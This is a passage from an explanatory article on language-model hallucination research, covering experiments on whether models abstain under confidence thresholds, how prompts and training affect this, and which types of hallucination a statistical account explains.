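The added line had a huge effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the penalty for errors rose. Anyone who saw only the 91% figure might wrongly conclude that the models were responding to the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues' results also depended heavily on whether the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty.

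Models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the only reason they guess. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models seem to adjust more to the threshold, but still not enough. In a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarises, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

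A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model rate its own answers, used labelled questions to convert the ratings into probabilities, and kept only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold now reduced the share of answers kept, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when the labelled questions and test questions came from different datasets, the method sometimes did worse than abstaining on everything.

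Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

Researchers disagree about why one model has trouble with many thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two explanations from earlier work: mixing thresholds during training makes the learning signal too noisy, or a single model lacks the capacity to perform well at every threshold. If the second is right, Kalai and colleagues' hope for one model that is best at all thresholds is misplaced.

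These results show that printing the new rule in a prompt isn't enough. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an equivalent rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The results don't refute the argument about incentives, however, since most of the models had never been trained to earn points under the new rule.

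### Which types of hallucination does this explain?

The account best explains invented details that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or the title of an obscure dissertation. In a closed-book answer, these are extrinsic hallucinations in Ji and colleagues' scheme and usually factual fabrications or contradictions in Huang and colleagues'. The account also predicts which subjects should produce more of them, and none of the taxonomies does. Many texts give the correct 2023 Nobel laureate, so the account explains less well why the model named Haruki Murakami.

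This explanation works much less well for intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source. When a model summarises an article that says the FDA approved a vaccine, the fact it needs is in its input. Kalai and Vempala wrote that there is "no clear statistical argument" that such errors must occur, because a developer could check each output against the source and discard any that contradict it.

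The 2025 bound allows for a source in the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues discuss one intrinsic case. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute this to a poor model, which receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. A related reasoning model spells the word out and counts correctly. The explanation is convincing, but it relies on knowing how the model reads text. The bound implies only that a model that misjudges letter counts will also write wrong ones.

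If "valid" means true, the theory doesn't cover additions that are true but unsupported by the source, such as the year in the summary of the London election. The scoring argument can still apply to errors measured against a source, because a test that gives no credit for "the article doesn't say" also rewards guessing.

Research on recall and internal states limits the account further. A count of missing facts can't explain the errors that Calderon and colleagues traced to failed recall. The validity test in Kalai and colleagues' proof uses only the probabilities a model gives to whole statements, but Orgad and colleagues' probes of internal states were sometimes better at detecting errors than output probabilities were. A model can therefore fail this test even when its internal states contain information that would help it pass.
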